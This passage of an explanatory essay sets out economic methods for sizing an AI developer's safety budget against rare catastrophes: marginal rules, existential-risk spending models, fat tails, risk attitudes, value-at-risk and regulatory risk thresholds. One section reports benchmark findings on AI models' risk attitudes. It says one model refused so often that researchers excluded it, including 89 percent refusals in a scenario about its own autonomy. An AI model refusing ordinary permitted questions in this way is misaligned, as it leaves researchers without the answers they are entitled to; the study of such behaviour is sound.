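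An AI developer faces a step of this kind when it considers delaying a release. By the earlier estimate, a month's delay costs $136 million. In the invented case, the delay would cost more than it saved even if it removed all the danger for a year, because the expected loss is only $100 million. With a starting chance of 1 in 100, the delay would pay for itself if it cut that year's risk by about 14 percent.

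Another simplification is the fixed yearly chance of attack. Real cyberattacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new flaw. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), each attack raises the chance of another soon afterwards, and protection loses value as technology changes. In the paper's simulations, a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one with a fixed plan. Adjusting in this way requires frequent attacks to respond to, and a developer guarding against a first catastrophe may have only near misses.

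Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou still recommend 37 percent as a general ceiling when attacks use AI, according to the University of Maryland Smith School's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They also list obstacles to using it, including extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach and the difficulty of valuing catastrophic losses. For rare, severe risks, these obstacles matter more than the 37 percent figure. If the starting chance in the invented case could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the ceiling could range from $3.7 million to $368 million.

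### Putting deaths into the calculation

If a failure would kill people, a developer needs a way to compare deaths with dollars. Economists use the *value of a statistical life*, their name for the $10 million figure in the airbag example. It is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. At $10 million a life, a failure that killed 10,000 people and damaged no property would count as a loss of $100 billion, the same as in the invented case.

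In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses this figure of $10 million a life to ask how much a society should spend to avoid extinction. Jones, who teaches at Stanford, has since gone on leave to Anthropic. The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's economic output, or GDP, in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than yearly GDP per American.

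In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period. As in the invented case, the removable part of the risk shrinks exponentially with spending. The baseline assumptions are:

- The extinction risk without any spending is 1 percent.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
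- The danger arrives after ten years.
- Future generations count for nothing.

A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption at the start of the ten-year period and about 120 at the end, because people have fewer years left to live and the value is discounted somewhat. The removable extinction risk is 0.5 percentage points, so removing all of it is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones calculates that the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If people also cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the best spending would be 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

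Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying most of the other assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

By Jones's test, the best amount to spend is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1: the value of removing the removable risk, in years of GDP; the share of that risk that one year's GDP would remove; and the number of years of spending. This is equivalent to *E* < *k*. In the baseline case, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. It would fall below 1 if spending were only a fifth as effective, or if the starting risk were 0.1 percent.

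The percentages look too high for Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person at current incomes. It would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to include only one year of the cost but all ten years of the benefit. If the cost covers all ten years, the product in Jones's test falls tenfold to 0.3, and the best spending in the baseline case is zero. The simulation results have the same problem.

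With that correction, and the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending would become worthwhile once the extinction risk exceeded about 2.4 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected model would justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. The model therefore supports very large spending if one accepts the researchers' estimates, but not if one thinks the risk is 1 percent or less.

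The effectiveness of spending is just as important and even less certain. Jones guessed what spending a year's GDP would achieve, rather than deriving it from data on safety research. A developer can at least observe whether its own security and testing budgets reduce the number of faults it finds.

### Losses with no clear upper limit

The marginal rule requires a figure for the expected loss, and sometimes none exists. The hypothetical failure always costs exactly $100 billion, but a real one could be far worse. If losses of $1 trillion, $10 trillion and $100 trillion are also possible, and protection cuts the chance of each at the same rate, the best budget depends on how quickly the probability falls as the losses grow.

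| Largest loss counted | Each tenfold larger loss is 1/100 as likely | 1/10 as likely | 1/5 as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $32 million | $32 million | $32 million |
| $1 trillion | $34 million | $46 million | $54 million |
| $10 trillion | $34 million | $54 million | $71 million |
| $100 trillion | $34 million | $60 million | $86 million |

The largest losses hardly matter if the probability falls a hundredfold at each step, but if it falls only fivefold, each larger loss adds more to the total than the one before, and the budget keeps rising as the developer adds larger disasters to the list. Statisticians call a distribution *fat-tailed* when extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly.

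The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that not knowing how widely outcomes vary creates fat tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, in which extremes are very rare, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. An analyst estimating the width from a limited number of observations must allow for the possibility that it is much larger than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible widths produces a curve with fatter tails, and no finite amount of data makes them thin.

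Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that losing a dollar hurts more as people become poorer. As outcomes get worse and consumption approaches zero, the harm from each further loss grows faster than the probability of those outcomes shrinks. There is then no limit to how much society should give up now to have a little more in the future. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

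An analyst can avoid an infinite answer by capping the loss, as Weitzman did by setting a minimum level of consumption. That level depends on something like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If this value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, the analysis has to include disasters that destroy 99 percent of consumption. If it is 1,000 times, the figure rises to 99.9 percent. The answer is then finite, but it depends on a value that nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman thought this problem could be legitimately avoided only where there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited.

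William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's theorem needs unusually strong assumptions. Losses must become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero, and either the tails must be very fat or people must be extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus imagined an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society would pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million, but real societies accept tiny chances of catastrophe when avoiding them is ruinously expensive.

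Nordhaus also looked for evidence of such tails in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of the ten-year periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. But among the largest declines, frequency fell quickly enough with size that the theorem would apply only if people were more risk-averse than economists normally observe. Nordhaus concluded that "no loaded gun" had turned up so far, but wanted analysts to watch for extreme events, including more exotic ones such as "robotic enslavement."

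This evidence is less reassuring about AI than about the climate. Nordhaus could use ancient ice to put an upper limit on how strongly the planet warms, but no comparable record limits the damage from a misaligned AI system. The economic records cover national crises that other countries survived and could help repair.

Nordhaus's other objection, which is more useful to a developer, is that the theorem concerns total expected loss and includes no policy, whereas a decision depends on how much of that loss an action would prevent. If no affordable protection could prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the budget, however large the losses. A developer can also repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer disasters included, a test Nordhaus illustrates with building rules for earthquakes. If the recommended budget levels off, as in the first column of the table, the marginal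 rule is usable. If it keeps rising, the result depends mainly on which disasters the analyst chose to leave out as too rare.

### Whether the money would save more lives elsewhere

Even when protection passes the marginal rule, someone can object that the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the whole $100 billion loss in the invented case consists of 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. At the stopping point, the last million dollars prevents a tenth of a death on average, so the developer is paying $10 million to save a life, compared with about $1.2 million for airbags.

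If the developer could always save a life elsewhere for $1.2 million, it should buy more protection only while the protection saves lives for $1.2 million each or less. The first million dollars of protection prevents about half a death on average, which is roughly $2 million per life saved, so the best protection budget would fall from $32.2 million to zero. If the chance of failure started at 1 in 100, the best budget would fall from $78 million to about $36 million.

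These figures are correct only if the cheaper opportunity is real and the money would go to it. American cars already have airbags, so another million dollars would not buy more safety at the old average price. A developer that cuts its safety budget is also more likely to buy computing power than to fund road safety. In Jones's model, people consume whatever they do not spend on reducing the risk, so the model does not compare AI safety with other ways of saving lives. The objection applies more to a government or a charity, which can move money between causes. A company that endangers other people may also owe them protection that it cannot replace with good works elsewhere.

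When a company's budget is fixed, money spent on one risk is unavailable for others. Suppose a developer has $40 million a year to divide between the invented failure and a second one with half the expected loss and the same cost scale. Without a fixed budget, it would spend $32.2 million on the first and $18.3 million on the second. With only $40 million, it should spend about $26.9 million and $13.1 million, so that the last dollar spent on each prevents $1.30 of expected loss. Any other division would prevent less loss in total. If a security team can show that its next dollar would prevent $1.10 of expected loss, it has met the marginal rule, but as long as the total stays at $40 million, that dollar should go to the other risks, where it would prevent more.

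## How attitudes to risk move the stopping point

The $32.2 million budget in the invented case suits a developer that cares only about average losses. Most people would also pay extra to avoid a small chance of a ruinous loss, and *risk attitude* describes how much. A more cautious developer should usually spend more on protection against rare failures, but economists took some time to work out when this is true, and a company that uses one standard measure of risk can conclude that it should spend nothing.

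### Four attitudes

Suppose a coin toss pays either €65 or €5, for an average of €35. A *risk-neutral* person values the toss at €35. A *risk-averse* person would rather have €30 for sure.

Suppose a coin toss pays €90 or €60, and a second toss will add or take away €20. The player must decide in advance whether to face the second toss after getting €90 or after getting €60. A person who is *prudent*, in the technical sense used here, chooses to face it after getting €90. Both choices have the same average and variance (a measure of spread), but the worst possible result is €60 for the prudent choice and €40 for the other.

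*Ambiguity aversion* is a dislike of not knowing the odds. If one bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, an ambiguity-averse person prefers to bet on the first bag, even when free to choose which colour wins.

Economists describe the first three attitudes with a *utility function*, a curve showing how much satisfaction a person gets from each level of wealth. The curve is a straight line for a risk-neutral person, but flattens as wealth grows for a risk-averse person, because each extra dollar matters less. For a prudent person, the value of an extra dollar also falls faster at low wealth than at high wealth. One common choice is the logarithm, which makes every halving of wealth equally bad and describes someone who is both risk-averse and prudent. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738, as Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013)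 recount in *Risk and choice*, a history of research on these questions.

### Why caution can mean less protection

In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from *self-insurance*, which makes it smaller. Against cyberattacks, firewalls are self-protection and backups are self-insurance. For an AI developer, sealing test environments is self-protection, and keeping agents away from systems where they could do great damage is self-insurance.

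Risk aversion always favours self-insurance, because the benefit comes when the loss happens and money is most needed. In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that risk aversion does not always favour self-protection, because if the failure happens anyway, the developer suffers the full loss and has also spent the money.

Suppose someone has $120 and might lose $100 of it. For $10, they can lower the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 on average, so a risk-neutral person doesn't mind either way. If the chance falls from 80 to 70 percent, the loss will probably still happen, and because they paid for the reduction, they will have $10 left instead of $20. A person with logarithmic utility refuses that offer but accepts if the chance falls from 15 to 5 percent.

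Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that, for a simple type of utility function, risk aversion increases self-protection only when the chance of loss is below one half. Gollier and colleagues explain that one half keeps appearing in this research because the variance of a single possible loss is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability, so it is greatest when *p* is one half. Lowering a probability that is already below one half makes the outcome less uncertain, but lowering one well above it makes the outcome more uncertain, which a risk-averse person dislikes. With other utility functions, the threshold can differ from one half.

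In the invented case, the chance of failure is far below any ordinary threshold. Suppose the developer's owners have $200 billion and a logarithmic utility function. Losing $100 billion, half their wealth, would be as bad for them as losing about $139 billion would be for a risk-neutral owner, so the best budget rises from $32.2 million to about $38.7 million. If they have only $110 billion, they would lose almost everything in the same failure, and the best budget is about $52 million.

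The owners with $200 billion would pay even more for self-insurance, which reduces the size of the loss. Cutting either the starting chance of failure or the size of the loss by a tenth reduces the expected loss by $10 million. They would pay up to about $14 million a year for the lower chance, but up to about $19 million for the smaller loss.

The wasted-money effect remains, but it is tiny when failure is rare. With logarithmic utility, it would lower the budget below the risk-neutral level only if the failure left the owners with less than about $2 million after they had paid for protection.

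### Prudence, and paying in advance

Prudence discourages self-protection. Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with two lotteries. The first pays 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The second pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4. Moving from the first to the second is like buying protection for one unit of money, because the good outcome becomes more likely but both outcomes are one unit worse. The two lotteries have the same average and variance, but a prudent person prefers the first, which has no protection, because its worst outcome is less bad.

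*The impact of prudence on optimal prevention* (Eeckhoudt and Gollier, 2005) generalizes this result. It shows that if a risk-neutral person would choose protection that leaves a one-half chance of loss, every prudent person would choose less protection. *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited* (Li and Dionne, 2010) finds that a prudent person may still spend more than a risk-neutral one, provided the prudence is not too strong and weakens as wealth grows. Protection then reduces the variance enough to make up for the worse outcome if it fails. In the invented case, $32.2 million of protection makes the worst outcome only 0.03 percent worse, so prudence gives the developer very little reason to spend less.

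All of this assumes that the developer pays for protection in the same period that it faces the danger, but it often pays earlier. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, showed that prudence *increases* protection in that case. Spending this year doesn't reduce next year's income, and a lower chance of loss makes the developer better off next year on average. Protection is then like saving for an uncertain future, which prudent people do more of.

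This reversal depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money spent on protection. Richard Peter showed in 2017 that if people can also choose how much to save, the original result returns, because they save less when they pay for protection and therefore have less when the loss comes. Peter's result applies to a developer that would otherwise have kept the money in reserve, while a developer that would have paid it out to shareholders is closer to Menegatti's case.

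The effect of risk aversion depends less on timing when losses are rare. In *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, Huber (2022) compared people who differ only in risk aversion and would divide their spending between years in the same way if nothing were uncertain. The more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance. They also buy more self-protection if the chance of loss is small enough, whether or not they can save.

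### When the odds themselves are in doubt

Ambiguity aversion can move the budget further than risk aversion, and in either direction. Suppose again that the yearly chance of failure is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, with odds of ten to one in favour of the lower figure. A developer that weights the two figures by those odds spends about $32 million. An ambiguity-averse developer gives the higher figure extra weight. It spends about $65 million if it treats the two as equally likely, and $78 million if it plans only for the higher one.

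Now suppose the developer accepts the 1 in 1,000 estimate but sees a 1 in 10 chance that the protection is useless. Averaging over that chance gives a budget of about $30 million. If ambiguity aversion leads the developer to act as though the chance were one half, the best budget falls to about $18 million. Gollier and colleagues report the same pattern in the theoretical literature, where the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on how ambiguity enters the probability of loss and need not reinforce the effect of risk aversion.

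How a cautious developer should respond to uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Doubts about how dangerous a model is favour more protection, but doubts about whether a safeguard works favour spending less on that safeguard, and perhaps more on a different one or on delay.

### What people do in experiments and surveys

Krieger and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Prudence and prevention*, measured people's attitudes in a laboratory and then had them choose how much to spend on preventing a loss. Prudent people chose significantly less prevention, as the one-period theory predicts. Risk aversion did not significantly predict their choices.

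In *Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss*, Masuda and Lee (2018) tested whether the timing of a possible loss affects how much people spend to prevent it. Some participants could lose money the same day, others a week later. Prudent people should have spent less than a risk-neutral person when the loss could come the same day, and more when it could come later. Participants spent less than the risk-neutral amount in both cases, which Masuda and Lee attribute to distorted perception of the probabilities.

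*Prudence and Prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2020) compared people's choices about gambles with a decision outside the laboratory, whether they had been vaccinated against influenza in the past year. The study used a panel that represents the Dutch population. In December 2009, 3,547 of its members had made choices like the first two gambles above, 1,386 of them for real money. Five choices were between a sure payment of €20 to €40 and the toss for €65 or €5, and five others tested prudence. About 45 percent of people made the prudent choice all five times. The main sample for the comparison with vaccination was 2,038 people over 40.

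Among people over 60 or with a chronic illness, prudent people were less likely to have had the vaccine. Mayrhofer and Schmitz found no such difference among younger, healthy people, few of whom get vaccinated anyway. Cancer screening is a form of self-insurance because it limits the harm from an existing disease. The theory therefore predicts that risk-averse people will get screened more, but neither risk aversion nor prudence was related to screening. This is a problem for the theory because its prediction about self-insurance is the more robust of the two.

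The studies support the claim that prudence and prevention can conflict, but they provide little evidence about a 1 in 1,000 catastrophe, because influenza is common and the burden of avoiding it is not negligible compared with the harm it usually does. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, suggest that economists' focus on risk aversion alone may partly explain why measured risk attitudes often predict real behaviour poorly. A developer's answers to a questionnaire about coin tosses would be weak evidence of how it will treat a rare disaster.

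### Risk measures that hide a rare loss

Companies often express caution through a formal risk measure instead of a utility function. A common one is *value at risk*. The 99 percent value at risk is the smallest amount for which there is at least a 99 percent chance that the year's loss will be no larger. In the invented case, there is a 99.9 percent chance of no loss, so the 99 percent value at risk is zero. A developer that minimises its spending plus its value at risk therefore spends nothing on protection.

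If the developer raises the confidence level to 99.95 percent, the measure excludes only losses with a chance of 5 in 10,000 or less. The failure is twice as likely as that, so the full $100 billion loss now counts. Halving the chance of failure costs about $14 million and removes the loss from the calculation, so the developer stops there. It would spend the same amount if the possible loss were $100 trillion.

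*Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) proves that this behaviour is general when there is one possible loss. A company that uses value at risk either does nothing, uses just enough self-protection to reach the threshold, or uses self-insurance alone. It never has a reason to combine self-protection and self-insurance, because value at risk does not depend on the size of a loss whose probability is below the threshold, or on small reductions in probability that leave it above the threshold.

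The measure can also discourage protection if it is too strict. In the earlier example, no amount of spending could bring the chance of failure below 1 in 100,000, because there was a 1 percent chance that the protection did not work at all. At a confidence level of 99.9995 percent, the threshold is 1 in 200,000, which the developer cannot reach. The measure therefore stays the same even if the failure becomes less likely, so the developer again spends nothing on protection.

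The usual remedy is to average the losses in the tail. *Tail value at risk* at 99 percent is the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. In the invented example, the $100 billion failure occurs in a tenth of those cases, so the measure is $10 billion. In general, for a failure with probability *p* and loss *L*, the tail average at confidence level *α* is *pL*/(1 − *α*), provided *p* is no greater than 1 − *α*. Any reduction in the probability or size of the loss therefore lowers the measure.

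| Confidence level | Spending under value at risk | Chance of failure left | Spending under the tail average | Chance of failure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $124 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 99.95% | $14 million | 1 in 2,000 | $184 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 99.99% | $46 million | 1 in 10,000 | $216 million | 1 in 50 million |

The tail average avoids the sudden stop but leads to extreme caution. At the 99 percent level, it multiplies the expected loss by 100, so the developer keeps spending until its last dollar prevents one cent of expected loss. Few companies that choose 99 percent by convention intend to be a hundred times as cautious as a risk-neutral one. A developer should work out the stopping point either measure implies before adopting it.

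A company that judges risk by the tail average may also want both self-protection and self-insurance. Chong shows that the best combination depends partly on costs. If the two compete for the same staff, more of one usually means less of the other. If one upgrade makes both cheaper, the company can increase both, although a higher confidence level weakens this effect. Making a failure less likely also reduces the benefit of limiting its damage, and the tail average magnifies that interaction.

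### Whose attitude should count

At Anthropic, the attitudes to risk of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer count unless they adopt someone else's. Founders often have most of their wealth in one company, which gives them a reason to fear its ruin, though people who start such companies may be unusually willing to take risks. Staff can lose both their jobs and their shares if the company fails. Shareholders who own small stakes in hundreds of companies have good reason to be nearly risk-neutral about any one of them, unless its failure would damage the whole economy.

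The same total loss can justify different budgets depending on who bears it. Suppose the $100 billion loss falls equally on 10 million people, each with $500,000 and a logarithmic utility function. Each person loses $10,000, and the best budget is $32.4 million, barely above the risk-neutral figure. If the loss instead falls equally on 100,000 people who have $1.1 million each, every person loses $1 million, and the best budget is about $52 million.

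This is a good reason to use the attitudes of the people who would be harmed, at least for the harm that falls on them. Risk aversion reflects how badly a loss hurts the person who bears it, and a shareholder's diversified portfolio doesn't protect someone else who loses their savings. But the people exposed have very different attitudes to risk, and many of them also want the benefits of AI sooner. A developer can at least run the calculation for several groups. In these examples the best budget ranges from $32 million to $52 million across attitudes, whereas a tenfold error in the starting probability moves it to zero or to $78 million. Where figures like these apply, disagreement about attitudes matters less than disagreement about the starting probability.

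Deaths need separate treatment because the value of a statistical life already reflects people's attitudes to their own risk of dying. Gollier and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, it equals *fear of ruin* divided by the chance of survival. Fear of ruin is how much a person would pay, per unit of probability, to reduce the chance of losing everything. If a developer values each death at $10 million and then adds a premium because individuals are risk-averse, it counts the same attitude twice. A premium for the special harm of many people dying at once would be a different judgement, which the developer would have to defend separately.

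### The attitudes of AI models

AI models now contribute judgements to risk assessment, as in Murray and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. When a model recommends how much protection to buy, its recommendation also reflects an attitude to risk, even if nobody specified one.

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from Rethink Priorities, measured attitudes to risk in nine models. The researchers offered each model a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with even odds, then varied the payment to find the amount at which the model switched between them. In one set of tests the payoffs were tokens with no stated use, and a model that maximised its average payoff would switch at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol switched there whether it was choosing for itself, for a person or for another AI. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person,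 and Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 and 7.8 respectively. Four of the nine models did not meaningfully distinguish between beneficiaries.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also more risk-averse when the stakes were higher. To avoid the risk, Opus 5 would accept about 5 percent less than a gamble's average payoff when that average was $10, and about 15 percent less when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8 percent. A developer that tests a model's attitude to risk on small sums could therefore misjudge how it will behave with large ones.

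Newer models were mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones, and the circumstances described in a scenario affected their choices less. The older models could usually calculate the average correctly but more often set it aside because of those circumstances. In one scenario, a manager of teachers' pensions had to choose between a steady fund and a riskier one with a higher average return. Opus 5 acknowledged the higher average but chose the steady fund, arguing that retirees could not easily recover from a shortfall. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most of the other models stayed close to neutral in nearly all of them. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt presented the gamble first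 and 1 percent of the time when the sure option came first.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in uncertain wind, judging how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, so the experiment could separate how dangerous they thought a situation was from what they then did. Five of the models kept the same order, from most to least cautious, in every task. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The people ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models fell within a narrow band. A developer that has several models review the same assessment may therefore get a narrower range of attitudes to risk than it would from several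 people.

Neither experiment tested a rare catastrophe. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, and they warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own. A model that is risk-neutral about a coin toss might treat a 1 in 5,000 chance as zero, or as intolerable. Before relying on a model's recommendation, a developer could give it a problem like the invented case, where the risk-neutral answer is $32.2 million, and see how much its answer changes when the instructions specify a different risk attitude.

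## Setting a maximum acceptable level of risk

A developer that follows the marginal rule weighs each dollar of protection against the loss it prevents, whatever its attitude to risk. Safety regulators often instead set a *risk threshold*, a stated maximum for the probability of a given harm. A plant's operator must then spend whatever it takes to stay below the threshold, and may not run the plant if no amount of spending would be enough.

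### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys risk limits in other industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees safety in British workplaces, is one of many regulators that use 1 in a million per year as a threshold for any one person's risk of death.

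These limits are hard to compare because their units differ. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year at the aviation limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of disaster, and a fleet of 10,000 such aircraft would average one disaster about every 11 years. A developer that set an hourly limit for each running copy of a model would likewise have to add up the risk across all the copies.

A limit on the risk to one person barely constrains a failure that could harm anyone. Suppose the $100 billion loss in the invented case consists of 10,000 deaths at random among 8 billion people. Even with no protection, each person's chance of dying from it is about 1 in 800 million a year, far below 1 in a million. Many regulators therefore set separate *societal* limits for events that kill many people at once.

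Societal risk limits vary widely. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. The following limits are all for an event that kills 1,000 people, and a developer's risk budget could differ greatly depending on which one it copied.

| Yearly limit | Where it comes from | Spending needed in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
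| 1 in 10,000 | Britain, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable above this | $46 million |
| 1 in a million | The same British rules: acceptable below this | $138 million |
| 1 in a billion | Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable above this | $276 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | The same Swiss rules: acceptable below this | $368 million |

A developer must also decide how many dangers one limit covers. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If a developer applied a limit of 1 in a million to four equally likely kinds of failure combined, the chance of each could be at most 1 in 4 million, and protecting against the invented failure would cost about $166 million.

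### As low as reasonably practicable

Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable regardless of cost. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (*ALARP*), which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The idea originated in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and has since spread to industries such as shipping and aerospace.

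Under the marginal rule, a developer stops spending when the last dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss, so ALARP requires more protection. How much more depends on how large a disproportion between cost and benefit counts as gross. If a developer counts harm at three times its value, it replaces *E* with 3*E* in the earlier formula, and the best spending becomes $20 million × ln 15, or about $54 million a year. The chance of failure falls to 1 in 15,000, and the last dollar prevents about 33 cents of expected loss. If it counts harm at ten times its value, the budget is $78 million and the chance is 1 in 50,000.

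With an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to spend $46 million whether or not the spending was proportionate. Applying the factor of three would then raise the total to $54 million. The developer could stop there, even though the risk would still be well above 1 in a million.

ALARP also requires a developer to reduce risk further when protection gets cheaper. If the cost scale fell from $20 million to $10 million, the developer in the invented case would spend only $34 million but would have to cut the chance to 1 in 30,000. A fixed limit would give it no reason to go further than before. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues object that the principle is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness is a problem when a developer judges its own case, because it can choose the factor after seeing how much the protection would cost.

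### Whether 1 in a million is worth paying for

To reduce the probability of the hypothetical failure to 1 in a million a year, the developer must cut it by a factor of 1,000. This costs $20 million × ln 1,000, or about $138 million a year, which is more than the expected annual loss without protection. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by half a cent.

The best case for spending the $138 million begins with the possibility that the $100 billion loss estimate is too low. Even under the marginal rule, a developer would spend that much if the failure could cost $20 trillion, or if the loss were $100 billion but the starting chance were 1 in 5. A limit therefore gives some protection against badly underestimating the danger. It also protects the people exposed to the failure, most of whom have not agreed to the risk, even when protecting them costs more than the average loss it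 prevents. The $138 million is affordable, since it is about 0.4 percent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's rate in the first half of 2026 and about the same as the estimated cost of delaying one model by a month.

The argument against setting a maximum is that the extra spending prevents little harm. Raising spending from $32 million to $138 million a year costs an extra $106 million and reduces expected annual loss by about $20 million. If the loss consists of deaths valued at $10 million each, the extra spending saves about two lives a year on average, at $53 million per life. The last dollars are spent at a rate of $2 billion per life saved. A developer with other neglected risks could almost certainly prevent more harm by spending the money on them.

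The developer may also be unable to meet the limit. If there is a 1 percent chance that the protection is useless, as assumed earlier, spending $138 million leaves a chance of failure of about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the limit. Beyond about $92 million, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the protection is useless, so the developer would do better to buy a second safeguard that does not depend on the first.

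If the invented figures are right, the case against paying to meet the limit is stronger. A developer that adopts the limit anyway needs to believe that the loss could be far larger than $100 billion, or that it owes the people exposed to the risk more protection than a calculation based on average losses would justify. Both are respectable reasons, but they lead to different limits, so the developer should state which one it relies on.

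### Should AI developers use risk thresholds?

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it states a figure. Stating the figure in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk the analysts found is acceptable. It also commits the company to act on the analysts' estimate.

The usual alternative to a risk limit is a *capability threshold*, a stated ability of a model that triggers extra protection. Ability is easier to test than risk but is only a stand-in for it. A model might be able to help with a weapon that nobody with access to the model wants to build. Companies that consider whether an ability could cause a disaster, but not how likely that is, may set their thresholds too strictly. They may also tolerate much more risk from one ability than from another without noticing.

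A common limit for every danger would remove that inconsistency. Koessler and colleagues argue that it would allocate safety resources consistently, but the allocation could still be inefficient. Suppose a second failure has the same starting chance and loss as the invented one but a cost scale of $60 million. Reducing its chance to 1 in a million would cost $414 million, and the last dollar would prevent a third as much expected loss as the last dollar spent on the first failure. The developer could prevent more harm for the same total by spending more on the first failure and accepting a higher risk from the second.

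If a regulator sets a risk threshold, companies can choose their own safeguards and have a reason to invent cheaper ones. But the regulator must then check the companies' risk estimates, and may have to produce its own.

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a limit gives companies a reason to estimate them too low. In the invented case, with a limit of 1 in a million, the developer saves $46 million a year each time it lowers its estimate of the starting chance tenfold. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different stages of a scenario to different assessors, so that one judges how much a model helps someone acquire a biological agent and another judges how much it helps them release it. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but it loses the advantage that Murray and colleagues gained by taking every value in a run from the same expert.

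Another difficulty is that people can use a general-purpose model in many ways, and its developer is not responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues answer that a risk limit can specify which harms it covers. Such a limit is most justified when a single event could cause enormous harm and the developer provides the model directly to users. Setting a limit also requires judging how much to value lives and future generations, but companies already make those judgements implicitly.

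They advise companies to combine a risk threshold with capability thresholds. A company first states the risk it will accept. It then uses scenarios to work out which AI abilities would push the risk above that level, and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those abilities become its capability thresholds, and it relies mainly on them for everyday decisions. Until risk estimates improve, the risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeds it might notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

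Treating the limit as one consideration among several is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives up part of the benefit of setting a limit, because a company can still decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

### Turning a limit into something measurable

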